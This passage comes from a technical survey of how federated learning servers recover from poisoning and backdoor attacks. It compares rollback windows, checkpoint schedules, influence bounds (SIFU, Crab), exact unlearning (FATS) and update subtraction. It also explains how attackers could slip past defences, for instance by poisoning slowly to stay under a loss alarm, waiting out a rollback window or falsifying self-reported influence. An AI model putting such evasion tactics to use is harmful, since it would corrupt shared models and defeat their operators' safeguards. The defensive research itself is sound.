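A window too short could still help if the rollback removed most of the poison. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures an attack's effect as the difference between the actual model and the one honest training would have produced. The displacement is the size of this difference. Each honest round between attacks approximately multiplies the difference by a matrix that depends on the curvature of the clients' error functions.

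As an illustration, replace that matrix with a single number ρ, the share of the displacement that survives each round, and let every poisoned round add one unit. After n poisoned rounds in a row, the displacement is

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1) = (1 − ρ^n) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, an attack that begins in round 20 causes a displacement of 8.5 by round 37 and 8.9 by round 40, so rolling back from round 40 to round 37 removes less than 5% of it. The displacement levels off at 10, where each round removes as much as the attacker adds. Neighbouring checkpoints are therefore almost equally poisoned late in a long attack.

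The table shows how many honest rounds the server would then need to reduce the displacement to 0.089, 1% of its value in round 40.

| Window | Model restored | Displacement | Honest rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | θ_40 | 8.9 | 44 |
| 3 rounds | θ_37 | 8.5 | 44 |
| 10 rounds | θ_30 | 6.9 | 42 |
| 20 rounds | θ_20 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 21 rounds | θ_19 | 0 | 0 |

The three-round rollback saves no honest rounds. Even a window one round too short leaves 23 honest rounds of recovery, because each one removes only a tenth of the poisoning's remaining effect. If ρ is 0.99, the effect takes 459 rounds to fall to 1%, instead of 44.

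Both values of ρ are plausible. In a direction where the clients' error functions have curvature h, one training step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten steps per round, a curvature of 1 gives a ρ of about 0.90, and a curvature of 0.1 gives 0.99. In a flat direction, where h is zero, ρ is 1 and the displacement never fades.

### Why displacement can mislead

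A real model can move in many directions, and a single number does not show how they differ. Suppose an attack moves the model by nine units in a direction where ρ is 0.9 and by one unit in a flat direction. After 44 honest rounds, the total displacement has fallen by 89%, but the movement in the flat direction is unchanged. If the backdoor depends on that movement, it may work as well as before.

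Sun and colleagues found evidence of this on Fashion-MNIST, using an attack that made the model misclassify chosen images. After each of ten attack rounds, they multiplied the displacement by the honest clients' matrix of second derivatives. A result near zero means honest training hardly corrects the displacement. The result was 3.56 for the first attack, which faded quickly. It was at most 0.07 for the other nine, whose effects persisted until the next attack. When the simulated attackers favoured flat directions, some attacks lasted longer.

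A large displacement can also be harmless. Two honest training runs that see the data in a different order may end far apart without either model having a backdoor. The attack success rate also doesn't fall in proportion to displacement. A classifier chooses the label with the highest score, so the displacement could halve without changing any answers, and a small further drop could then change many. Measured lifespans, which range from about ten rounds to more than a thousand, are better evidence of how long a particular backdoor lasts. The displacement model is more useful for comparing attack schedules.

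### How the timing of the attack matters

The next table applies the model to six schedules. In each case the alarm comes in round 40, the server has a three-round window and ρ is 0.9.

| Poisoned rounds | Window needed | Displacement in round 40 | Displacement in θ_37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 40 | 3 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 20 to 40 | 21 | 8.91 | 8.50 |
| 1 to 40 | 40 | 9.85 | 9.80 |
| 20 only | 21 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
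| 20 to 30 | 21 | 2.39 | 3.28 |
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 31 | 1.51 | 0.70 |

If the attacker poisons only round 20, rolling back from θ_40 to θ_37 makes the model worse, because θ_37 has had three fewer honest rounds to recover. Rebuilding those rounds at best restores the model to its state before the rollback. After a late alarm about a single poisoned update, the server would do better to expel the client and keep the current model.

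If an attacker is present from round 1, only θ_0 is clean, so the window has to cover the entire run. SlideFU can restore θ_0 only at its first check for attackers, which happens when the window fills. If that check misses the attacker, no later rollback can reach a model free of the attacker's influence.

An attacker can also stop poisoning and wait for the window to move past the poisoned rounds. Suppose a client poisons rounds 20 to 30 and then trains honestly. From round 33 onwards, a three-round window contains only honest updates, although the clients computed all of them from a poisoned model. SlideFU's trust factor uses only a client's latest two updates, so it no longer reflects the poisoning either. During a three-round wait, the displacement shrinks by 27% if ρ is 0.9 but by only 3% if ρ is 0.99, so an attacker with a long-lasting backdoor loses little by waiting.

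With intermittent attacks, the required window depends on the first poisoned round. The three-round rollback in the last row still removes more than half of the displacement, because most of the earlier poison has faded. If ρ were 0.99 and the attacker had poisoned every tenth round for hundreds of rounds, it would remove only 7%, assuming the alarm came in the same round as an attack. In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, each round had a 10% chance of being attacked, so three consecutive rounds had a 73% chance of containing no attack.

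### Attacks that stay below the alarm

A slow attack can overwrite the clean checkpoints without being detected. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) proposes keeping only one checkpoint, the last model the server approved. Before each round, a group of clients measures the current model's loss (a score for its errors) on their own data. If the average is more than 1.25 times the approved model's loss, the server restores the checkpoint. Otherwise, the current model becomes the new checkpoint.

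The scheme works with secure aggregation. In a test with 11 honest clients and one crude attacker that sent random noise, the model reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attack. The same noise ruined training under plain federated averaging.

But an attacker who raises the loss by 20% per round never triggers the alarm. Starting from 0.50, the loss would rise to 0.60, 0.72, 0.86 and 1.04, more than doubling in four rounds, and each new model would replace the previous checkpoint. Honest clients' training would push the loss back down, so a real attacker might need longer. A backdoor may not noticeably raise the loss. Keeping a larger number of recent checkpoints would only delay the deletion of the last clean one.

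Poisoning slowly also has a drawback for the attacker, because a weak attack may do little damage. In the displacement model, the displacement from an attack at a tenth of the usual strength levels off at one unit if ρ is 0.9 and at ten units if ρ is 0.99. Slow poisoning is therefore much more effective when its effects last longer.

### When a short window is enough

If the server catches every attack in the round it begins, d equals a and a window of one round is enough. Both BaFFLe and the scheme by Assumpcao and Villas depend on detecting attacks this quickly. Prompt rollback can be valuable even against crude attacks, because Assumpcao and Villas found that accuracy sometimes did not recover after a severe attack, even over several attack-free rounds.

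The repeated expulsions that Cai and colleagues rely on stop new poison from arriving, but the server still depends on honest training to remove the old poison. Suppose 20 of 50 clients have been malicious since round 20, and the server expels ten of them in round 40 and the other ten in round 50. With a three-round window, the second rollback restores θ_47, which still contains poison from as far back as round 20.

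A short window also looks effective when the poison fades quickly, but then the server could expel the attacker and keep training, as in the three-client example. A short window helps most when the poison is durable and the server detects it almost immediately.

### Training that forgets

Some methods change training so that poison fades faster. In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), if the global model's parameter vector is longer than a limit c after any round, the server scales it down to length c. In every round except the last, the server then adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter, and the next round starts from the noisy model. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and the system outputs the answer that most of them give.

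CRFL also calculates a certified radius for each input. If the attackers changed their training examples by less than this radius, the model gives the same answer as it would have without the backdoor, apart from a small chance of statistical error. To calculate the radius, a real server would have to guess the number of attackers, the share of their data they poison and how much they enlarge their updates. The calculation also assumes that all the attackers strike once, in the same round. Xie and colleagues suggest extending it to regular attacks by analysing each period in turn.

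The proof limits how different the noisy poisoned model can be from the noisy clean one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Each honest round after the attack multiplies this limit by

2Φ(c/σ) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the factor is the probability that a normally distributed number falls within c/σ standard deviations of its mean. It takes this form because clipping keeps the two models within 2c of each other, and the noise then makes them harder to tell apart. As the limit shrinks, the certified radius grows, and with unlimited honest rounds it would cover a backdoor of any size.

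In practice, this forgetting requires a very large amount of noise. The table gives the factor for several values of c/σ. The last column compares the typical length of the noise with the maximum length of the model for a simple MNIST classifier with 7,840 weights.

| c/σ | Factor per honest round | Rounds needed to halve the limit | Length of noise compared with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 2 | 89 times |
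| 2 | 0.954 | 15 | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.997 | 257 | 30 times |
| 200 | Almost exactly 1 | More than 10^8000 | 0.4 times |

Xie and colleagues set σ to 0.01 and c to more than 2, so c/σ was always above 200. At these settings, honest rounds add almost nothing to the certificate. They noticed that training longer did not increase the largest certified radius and attributed this to numerical problems. A computer does round the factor to 1, but exact arithmetic would make no useful difference.

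The poison may still fade faster than the proof guarantees. When Xie and colleagues attacked an MNIST model in round 20, 40 or 60, the distance between the poisoned and clean models shrank over the following rounds. However, the theory assumes convex error functions, and they tested only logistic regression, a simple classifier that satisfies this assumption. Their results are therefore little evidence of how quickly poison fades in deep networks.

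More noise during training allowed CRFL to certify larger radii but reduced accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports a severe case in which enough noise to stop one backdoor in most rounds reduced the model's normal accuracy by nearly half compared with plain federated averaging.

In FL-WBC, Sun and colleagues' own defence, honest clients add noise only to parameters whose gradients hardly change during local training, because poison tends to persist there. In tests with one poisoned image, FL-WBC brought the model's confidence in the attacker's label below 50% within one round when clients had similar data, and within five rounds when they did not. Normal accuracy fell by less than 5%. For the same loss of accuracy, methods that added noise to every parameter took more than five rounds when clients had similar data and more than ten when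 they did not.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under FL-WBC, the displacement moves at least a certain distance from where the attack left it. This is weaker than a guarantee of forgetting, because the displacement need not move towards zero.

### Keeping a few older checkpoints

A server can also prepare for late detection by keeping a few older global models alongside a dense recent window. Bar-On, Dinur and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Backup Strategies Against Cyber Attacks*, study a similar problem for computer backups, in which malware secretly infects a machine and spoils every later backup, and the owner discovers it only after some time. They warn against rotating through backup devices too quickly, for instance by using one memory stick for each day of the week. A sliding window rotates models in the same way, because each new model replaces the oldest.

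Bar-On and colleagues divide the work lost in recovery into two parts. The work done since the infection is lost under any backup schedule. The rest is the work done between the last clean backup and the infection, which a good schedule keeps small. In the example with a = 20 and d = 40, the server has to repeat 21 rounds, plus any rounds between its latest clean checkpoint and θ_19.

*Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple rule for spreading a fixed number of checkpoints over a run of unknown length. With eight checkpoints, the server first saves rounds 1 to 8. It then saves every second round, deleting an odd-numbered checkpoint each time, until it holds the even rounds from 2 to 16. After that it doubles the spacing again. If it always deletes the oldest eligible checkpoint, in round 40 it holds the models from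 rounds 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32 and 40. It can therefore restore θ_16 and repeat 24 rounds, only three more than the minimum.

Under this rule, the longest gap between checkpoints can be about twice as long as it would be with even spacing. Bar-On and colleagues prove that the best possible schedules reduce this ratio to about 1.39 when the number of checkpoints is large. At that ratio, with 100 checkpoints over 2,000 rounds, the server would have to repeat at most about 28 extra rounds, whenever the attack began. A dense window of 100 models would need no extra rounds for a delay of up to 99 rounds, but it would contain no clean model after a longer delay.

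A mixed schedule could keep θ_0 and the two latest models whose round numbers are multiples of 1, of 2, of 4, and so on up to 1,024. In round 40, the server would then hold the models from rounds 0, 16, 32, 36, 38, 39 and 40. It can undo a very recent attack exactly, and for the attack that began in round 20 it can again restore θ_16. After 2,000 rounds it holds at most 23 models, and it never goes back more than four times as far as necessary. But if it has discarded the old updates, the remaining clients must train in every repeated round, whereas in SlideFU they train in only one.

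With these schedules, the server must also decide which checkpoint is clean. Bar-On and colleagues assume that an investigation reveals the time of infection. In the *Sharp Gaussian approximations* simulations, the average estimate of the attack's start was within about 15 steps of the true start for all but the weakest attack, even though the alarms came much later. But individual estimates were sometimes 60 steps too late. An error that large could lead the server to restore a poisoned model even though it still had a clean one.

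## Choosing the rollback point by measured influence

A server may not know when an attack began, but it can calculate how far an expelled client moved the global model. It can then restore the latest checkpoint on which that client had little influence. The server does not need to estimate a, the first poisoned round, because it treats everything the client sent as suspect.

### Adding up a client's influence

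Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, measure a client's influence in one round as the distance between two averages:

Δ_c(θ) = ‖average update with client c − average update without client c‖

All the updates start from the same global model θ. In round 1 of the three-client example, where C sends +20, the average is 4.65 with C and 0.81 without it, so Δ is 3.84. If C had sent its honest update of +1.5, Δ would have been 0.14.

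Later training can shrink or enlarge the effect of an early update, so the server cannot simply add these numbers up. SIFU weights them instead:

Ψ(n, c) = Σ_s B^((n−s−1)K) · Δ_c(θ_s), for s from 0 to n − 1

K is the number of training steps each client takes per round, and B is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two models. Each round, the server therefore multiplies the previous total by B^K and adds the new Δ. The displacement model in the previous section follows the same recursion, with ρ in place of B^K and one unit in place of each measured Δ.

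Ψ is a sensitivity bound, an upper limit on how far client c has moved the model after n rounds. In the three-client example, B^K is 0.5. If C sends +20 twice, Δ is 3.84 in round 1 and 4.30 in round 2, so Ψ is 0.5 × 3.84 + 4.30 = 6.22. This equals the distance between the poisoned model, 8.44, and the retrained one, 2.22. In larger models the true distance can be well below the limit.

B depends on the clients' error functions. It is below 1 if they are strongly convex and 1 if they are only convex. For non-convex functions, such as those of neural networks, it is 1 + ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient can change.

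### The rollback rule

The server sets a threshold, Ψ*, and restores the latest model for which Ψ is at most Ψ*. Suppose a client's Δ is 0.1 in every round and Ψ* is 0.5.

| B^K | Ψ after round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Model restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | θ_6 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | θ_5 |
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.95 | θ_4 |

The server restores the same model whether the alarm comes in round 10 or round 2,000. When B^K is 0.9, Ψ levels off at 1, so a threshold of 1 or more would let the server keep the current model. For the other two values of B^K, Ψ grows without limit.

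After the rollback, the server adds random noise to the restored model, and the remaining clients resume ordinary training. SIFU does not reuse old updates, so the server does not need to store them. The server keeps one checkpoint per client, the last model before that client's Ψ exceeded the threshold. If B is below 1, Ψ can fall again while a client is absent, and a later model may then qualify. Keeping only the earlier checkpoint is safe but makes the clients repeat more rounds.

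SIFU also handles repeated removals. Suppose the server returns to θ_20 to remove one client, retrains, and then has to remove another. If the second client passed its threshold after round 12, the server goes back to θ_12 and discards the first recovery. Otherwise it may be able to restart from a model produced during that recovery. The guarantee for the first client still holds in both cases.

### What the noise certifies

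Because a small distance alone does not prove that a backdoor is gone, SIFU adds noise to hide the remaining influence. The noise provides a guarantee called certified unlearning. For any set of possible models,

P(unlearning gives a model in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in the set) + δ

The same inequality must hold with unlearning and retraining exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee.

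The set could be all models with an attack success rate above 50%. Suppose retraining without the attacker would produce such a model in 0.1% of runs. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, unlearning produces such a model in at most 1.3% of runs. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

Fraboni and colleagues set ε to 10 and δ to 0.01 in their experiments. They calculate the standard deviation of the noise as

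σ = Ψ* · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

At these settings, σ is 0.31 times Ψ*. For CIFAR-10, the chosen σ is 0.05, which allows the removed client to have moved the restored model by at most 0.16. The formula comes from a standard differential privacy theorem that covers only small values of ε. At an ε of 10, an exact calculation for this amount of noise gives a δ of about 0.04 instead of 0.01.

Every parameter receives noise, so the total disturbance is much larger than the influence it hides. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length of about 50, which is about 300 times the permitted influence of 0.16. The server could roll back less and add more noise, but the model might then never recover its accuracy.

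Unlike SlideFU's bound, this guarantee compares the result with a model trained from θ_0 without the client, so it counts any influence the client had before the checkpoint.

### Does the proof cover attackers?

The proof covers any update from the removed client, including one unrelated to its data, because the client affects the calculation only through Δ. The server measures Δ from what the client sent, so an update of +20 produces a large Δ.

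However, the proof requires the remaining clients to train honestly. It uses B to limit how much each client's responses to two different models can differ. An undetected attacker's responses can differ by any amount, so the limit no longer holds.

SIFU can also underestimate the influence of coordinated attackers. To remove a group, it uses the largest Ψ of any one member, although the members may all push the model in the same direction. Suppose 10 of 100 equal clients send +1 and the rest send 0, so the average is 0.1. Removing one attacker lowers the average by only about 0.009, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.1. With B at 1 and the threshold Ψ* at 0.5, SIFU would restore θ_55, but the group's joint influence reaches the threshold after round 5.

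This does not contradict the theorem for repeated removals, which guarantees only that each client is unlearned individually. The same proof would work for a group if the server measured the group's joint Δ. But the server does not know in advance which clients are attackers, so it would have to keep each client's updates.

The measurement is also reliable only if whoever reports it is honest. Fraboni and colleagues note that if clients mask their updates for privacy, each client can calculate its own Δ from the new global model and its local one. A malicious client could then report a value close to zero.

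The certificate is also weak for neural networks, where the theorem requires a B above 1 but the experiments set B to 1. With the CIFAR-10 settings of five steps per round and a learning rate of 0.01, even a β of 1 would multiply the influence of the first round by about 138 after 100 rounds. A realistic β could be much larger, and the server would then have to return almost to θ_0.

To justify their choice, Fraboni and colleagues trained models with and without a client and compared the true distance between them with Ψ at B = 1. The bound held in every setting they tried, including some in which training did not converge. This suggests that the theoretical B is far too cautious for ordinary training, but it doesn't prove that B = 1 is safe, because the tests did not include an attacker trying to increase its influence.

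Later work has not closed this gap. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also adapts the noise to the data being removed, but its guarantees rely on training steps that bring models closer together. It identifies controlling sensitivity under non-linear training as the main obstacle for deep models. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that unlearning can need much less noise than differential privacy, because the server has to consider only the data it retains instead of the worst possible dataset. This would make a later rollback point practical, provided the server can still establish a valid limit on the client's influence.

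### SIFU's experiments and the watermark test

Fraboni and colleagues simulated 100 clients with 100 examples each on five image datasets. They first gave each unlearning method 25%, 33% or 50% of the original training time. On four of the five datasets, SIFU came closest to matching retraining in accuracy on both the removed clients' data and the remaining data.

In another test, the server removed clients in three batches of ten and trained until the model reached a target accuracy. SIFU was 52% faster than retraining on average, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. When the server added noise to the final model without rolling back, the model never returned to the target accuracy. SIFU's speed depends on how much noise is added. With very little, the server has to restore θ_0, and with a great deal it keeps the final model. At the best setting, SIFU was two to five times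 as fast as retraining.

They then repeated the removals with watermarked data, setting ten pixels in each client's images to the maximum value. On every dataset with a convolutional network, SIFU again gave the best combination of speed and forgetting. FedEraser forgot the removed clients' data about as well but took longer than retraining.

The watermark resembles a backdoor trigger, but the test measured accuracy on the removed clients' data, not whether the marked pixels could force a chosen answer. The description also mentions no false labels. The result therefore supports SIFU as a method of forgetting data, but these experiments did not test it against an actual backdoor.

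### Crab: a threshold relative to honest influence

Jiang and colleagues designed Crab specifically for recovery from poisoning. Like SIFU, it restores the latest model that the attackers have not influenced too much. It then replays stored updates with FedEraser's calibration, and the remaining clients train briefly in every replayed round.

Crab saves storage by keeping only updates that seem important. The server divides training into periods, each ending when the model's error score has fallen by 10%. Within each period, it selects the 60% of rounds in which the global model changed most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive models. From each of those rounds, it stores the 70% of client updates closest in direction to the combined update. A run of 40 rounds with 20 clients produces 800 updates, of which the server stores about 336.

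After detecting the attackers, the server adds up how much their stored updates changed the result in each stored round. It restores the latest model for which this total is at most β times the accumulated influence of the honest clients. The default β is 0.3, so Crab deliberately accepts a model that still contains some poison. It adds no noise to hide that poison.

A relative threshold allows more poison when an attack begins late. Suppose the server stores every round, the honest clients contribute one unit of influence per round, and the attackers do the same once they begin. If they begin in round 11, the rule permits four poisoned rounds. If they begin in round 101, it permits 42 because the honest total is much larger. The server could then restore θ_142, even though honest training may have removed none of the poison.

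The selective storage can also hide an attacker's influence, because the server selects clients by the direction of their updates and a backdoor update can point in an unusual direction. Jiang and colleagues argue that a malicious client had a negligible effect if the server did not store its updates, but small effects can add up over many rounds. Suppose 19 honest clients send identical updates of length 1 and one attacker sends an update of length 1 at right angles to them. The attacker's cosine with the combined update is only 0.05, so the server discards its update and later records no influence. After 20 such rounds, the attacker has moved the model by one unit in its chosen direction.

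### Crab's results

The experiments used 20 clients and 40 rounds, with 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious. Crab restored a model from rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious and from rounds 2 or 3 when half were, so the server returned almost to the beginning of training in every case.

Because the rollback goes back so far, it saves little work compared with starting from the beginning. With 60% of rounds stored, replaying the whole run would take 24 rounds, and starting after round 6 reduces that to about 20. Crab saves more by skipping rounds and making each round shorter. On MNIST, a recovery round took 0.68 seconds, less than half as long as a retraining round, but on CIFAR-10 it took 11.64 seconds, compared with 12.14 for retraining.

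In the strongest backdoor attack on MNIST, half of the clients trained the model to classify images with a white patch as the digit 0.

| MNIST model | Accuracy on normal inputs |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 46.69% |
| Recovered by Crab | 88.11% |
| Retrained from scratch | 93.28% |

Crab's recovered models had an attack success rate of about 10%. This is roughly chance level, because about a tenth of the test images truly belonged to the target class. The backdoor was therefore almost ineffective, although the recovered model was still five points less accurate than the retrained one. The attack had also halved the poisoned model's accuracy, which made it much more visible than most backdoors.

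The choice of β has less support. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy only from 81.33% to 80.48%, but at 0.9 accuracy fell noticeably and fluctuated. Jiang and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the restored model already contained the backdoor. However, they report only accuracy for this test, so the results don't show at which β the backdoor begins to survive. They do report the attack success rate for a separate test that varied the share of rounds stored, where it rose to nearly 15% when the server kept only 30% of rounds.

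Crab's theorem guarantees less than the term "certified recovery" suggests. Like SlideFU's theorem, it assumes that the recovered and retrained models both start from the rollback point, so it ignores any poison in that checkpoint. The proof also only bounds how far each model moves from that shared start and adds the two distances, so the bound would hold even if the models moved in opposite directions.

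### Rewind-to-Delete: a guarantee for non-convex training

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, prove a certificate that covers non-convex error functions without assuming that B is 1. Their method is for training on one computer. After T steps of gradient descent, the server rewinds R steps to a checkpoint, takes R new steps on the retained data and adds noise to the final model. The noise has standard deviation

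σ = 2mG · h(R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

where

h(R) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−R) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^R

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number removed, L bounds how quickly gradients can change, and G bounds the length of any example's gradient. The part of h in square brackets bounds the influence that the removed data had gained by the checkpoint. The last factor accounts for the growth of that influence during the R new steps.

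If the server rewinds all T steps, h is zero and the method becomes ordinary retraining without noise. Rewinding fewer steps saves computation but requires noise. The table gives the noise for T = 500 and ηL = 0.01, when the removed data are a tiny share of the total.

| Share of training rewound | Noise compared with no rewinding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |
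| 100% | 0% |

At these settings, rewinding half the run reduces the required noise by only 8%. The theorem allows for the possibility that early influence grows at every later step, so most of the benefit comes from removing the earliest steps. A short rewind can still work in practice, but it only slightly reduces the noise required for the guarantee.

The assumptions suit the removal of personal data better than recovery from arbitrary poisoning. Mislabelled examples still have gradients, and G may limit their length, but an attacker who sends +20 can exceed that limit unless the server clips the updates. The noise also grows with m/n, so removing a fifth of the data requires far more noise than removing one person's records. If nobody saved a checkpoint, Mu and Klabjan can reconstruct one by solving the training steps backwards, but this requires all the original data, including the part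 to be removed, which a federated server could not count on an attacker to provide.

The experiments removed 1–2% of the data from a hospital dataset and from a set of photographs of 100 celebrities. The table shows results for the photographs, which the model classified as male or female. All scores are areas under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows how well a membership inference attack distinguished the removed data from data the model had never seen.

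| Model | Removed people | Test images | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10% rewound | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.563 |
| 36–37% rewound | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.520 |
| 74% rewound | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.533 |
| Retrained without noise | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.497 |

All three rewound models used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, regardless of the amount the theorem required for a given ε. They did worse than the retrained model on the removed people and on the test images, so the noise probably accounts for some of the apparent forgetting. Rewinding further did not consistently weaken the membership attack. The experiments did not include a backdoor.

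Some certified methods avoid rewinding. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, calculate a correction from the curvature of the error function, add noise and apply it to the finished model. They report that this takes up to 97% less time than retraining. But their main proof assumes strongly convex functions. The method also relies on the client whose data are being removed to calculate the correction, and an attacker could refuse or falsify it.

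### Restarting before the client first took part

A server can avoid both noise and influence estimates by returning to the model before the removed client's first update. FATS (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) achieves exact unlearning this way. The resulting model has the same probability distribution as one retrained without the client, so both ε and δ are zero. If the server never selected the client, it can keep the current model. Otherwise it retrains from the client's first round.

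This works because the server selects clients at random. Given that it did not choose client c in the first 30 rounds, those rounds are just as likely as they would have been if c had never registered, so they need no correction, whatever c sent later.

The saving depends on how rarely each client participates. If the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round, a client first takes part in round 10 on average. With 1,000 clients, the average is round 100. FATS is designed to keep each client's effect on the distribution of models small. Ng and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if training follows the FATS schedule from the start.

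Rollback avoids much less retraining when there is a group of attackers. If ten of 100 clients are attackers and each round uses ten clients, there is a 67% chance that the first round includes at least one attacker, in which case the server would have to retrain from scratch.

*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to individual examples. Clients estimate which direction improves the model by testing small random changes to it, and record which examples they used at each step. To remove an example, the server keeps the steps before that example was first used and repeats the rest. This took up to 56.1% less time than retraining from the start.

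A second version can also keep some of the affected steps. Clients add noise to each update during training. When an example is deleted, the algorithm checks how likely the recorded noisy update would have been without it. If the update would have been half as likely, the algorithm keeps it with 50% probability, and otherwise generates a replacement and repeats the later steps. The check requires the client to recalculate its update truthfully from its records, so only the simpler version is of much use after a poisoning attack, and the server would need its own record of which clients took part in each round.

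### Distances compared with a three-round window

The table compares how far back each method would go if the server identified an attacker in round 40. It uses the worked example for SIFU, the measured range for Crab and an average client for FATS.

| Method | Rollback point | Rounds undone |
|---|---|---|
| SlideFU, three-round window | θ_37 | 3 |
| FATS, 10 of 100 clients per round | About θ_9 | About 31 |
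| Crab, few attackers | θ_5 to θ_7 | 33–35 |
| SIFU, Δ = 0.1, Ψ* = 0.5 and B = 1 | θ_5 | 35 |
| Crab, half of clients malicious | θ_2 to θ_3 | 37–38 |

SIFU would need a larger threshold to certify a return to θ_37. The client's total influence by that point is 3.7 instead of 0.5, so the server would have to add 7.4 times as much noise, whereas SlideFU adds none.

The longer rollbacks are not always necessary. If the attacker trained honestly until round 37 and poisoned only the last three rounds, θ_37 is clean and the condition on W holds. SIFU and FATS would still undo more than 30 rounds, because both remove the attacker's honest updates along with the poisoned ones. If the attacker first joined in round 38, it had no earlier influence, and both methods could also restore θ_37.

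Knowing reliably when the attack began would reduce this waste. If the server knew that the client had been honest before round 20, it could start SIFU's sum there. With the same Δ and threshold, it could restore θ_24 and add noise, undoing 16 rounds instead of 35. Poisoned updates may have a larger Δ than honest ones, in which case the server would restore an earlier model, though never one before θ_19. But if the client had begun poisoning before round 20, the sum would omit that earlier influence and the certificate would no longer hold.

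## Removing poison from recent updates without rewinding

Rolling back works only if the server has a clean or nearly clean checkpoint. Other methods keep the current model, try to remove the poison from it, and then rely on further training to restore any lost accuracy. The server doesn't need checkpoints or have to work out when the attack began, but it needs evidence of what the attacker changed. Most of these methods get that evidence from the attacker's own updates.

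### Subtracting everything the attacker sent

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, keep a running total of each client's updates. Once the server identifies an attacker, it calculates

repaired model = current model − (sum of the attacker's updates) / N

where N is the number of clients. This ignores forward coupling, the dependence of later updates on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues include a term for it in their derivation, but the server cannot calculate it from the totals and leaves it out.

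The missing term can be very large. Suppose C in the three-client example sends +20 in each of ten rounds. C raises the parameter by 4 per round, while A and B pull it back harder the further it gets from their own data. After ten rounds, the parameter is 12.55. C's contributions add up to 40, so subtracting them gives −27.45, whereas retraining would have given 2.62. The subtraction overshoots because A and B had already undone most of the damage.

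Wu and colleagues found a similar collapse in most of their image models. They simulated ten clients with similar data, one of which planted a backdoor from the first round. Before the repair, the backdoors in the table worked on at least 96% of triggered inputs.

| Dataset | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after subtraction | Attack success after subtraction | Accuracy after distillation | Attack success after distillation |
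|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 93.6% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.1% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16 network) | 84.1% | 32.9% | 0.0% | 84.8% | 2.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 91.6% | 5.6% | 92.9% | 7.5% |

Subtracting the attacker's updates does not guarantee a clean model. The argument that it does assumes that only those updates contain the backdoor, but the honest clients computed their updates from a backdoored model. A low attack success rate is also weak evidence of a clean model when the model gets most inputs wrong.

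The results after distillation are better evidence. In distillation, the server runs clean, unlabelled inputs through both the backdoored model (the teacher) and the damaged model (the student), and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The teacher behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so the student relearns the normal task without the backdoor. On MNIST, this worked as long as fewer than 10% of the server's images contained the trigger.

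Subtraction may contribute less to the cleaning than the table suggests. When Wu and colleagues distilled the same CIFAR-10 teacher into a new, untrained network, attack success was only 1.7%, but accuracy was 78.6%. Starting from the subtracted model mainly added six points of accuracy. Subtraction mattered more when honest clients did the repair. After subtraction, their training restored accuracy and left little of the backdoor. Without subtraction, the backdoor still worked on at least 76% of triggered inputs after their training.

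*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) uses subtraction without distillation for vehicles that jointly train a model to classify road conditions. The server sums a client's updates that passed its filter, divides the sum by the average number of accepted clients per round, and subtracts the result. This only approximates what the client contributed. If a client sent the same update in a round with 10 accepted clients and in one with 20, it contributed 1/10 + 1/20 = 0.15 of that update, but the server subtracts 2/15 ≈ 0.133.

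The subtraction is also much smaller than in Wu and colleagues' experiments. At the default settings, three detections in a row are enough to expel a client, and the filter blocks each update it detects. The subtracted total therefore contains only the poisoned updates that the filter missed, plus any honest updates.

Liu and Papadimitratos tested label flipping but no backdoors. In one experiment, 30 of 100 vehicles labelled water-covered roads as dry. With detection and expulsion alone, the final model recognised 75% of water-covered roads, and subtraction raised this to 88%. A model trained without an attack recognised only 72%, although its overall accuracy was the same, at 85%. Subtraction probably pushed the model too far towards predicting "water", a mild form of the overshoot in the three-client example.

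### FAUN: a direction from ten rounds

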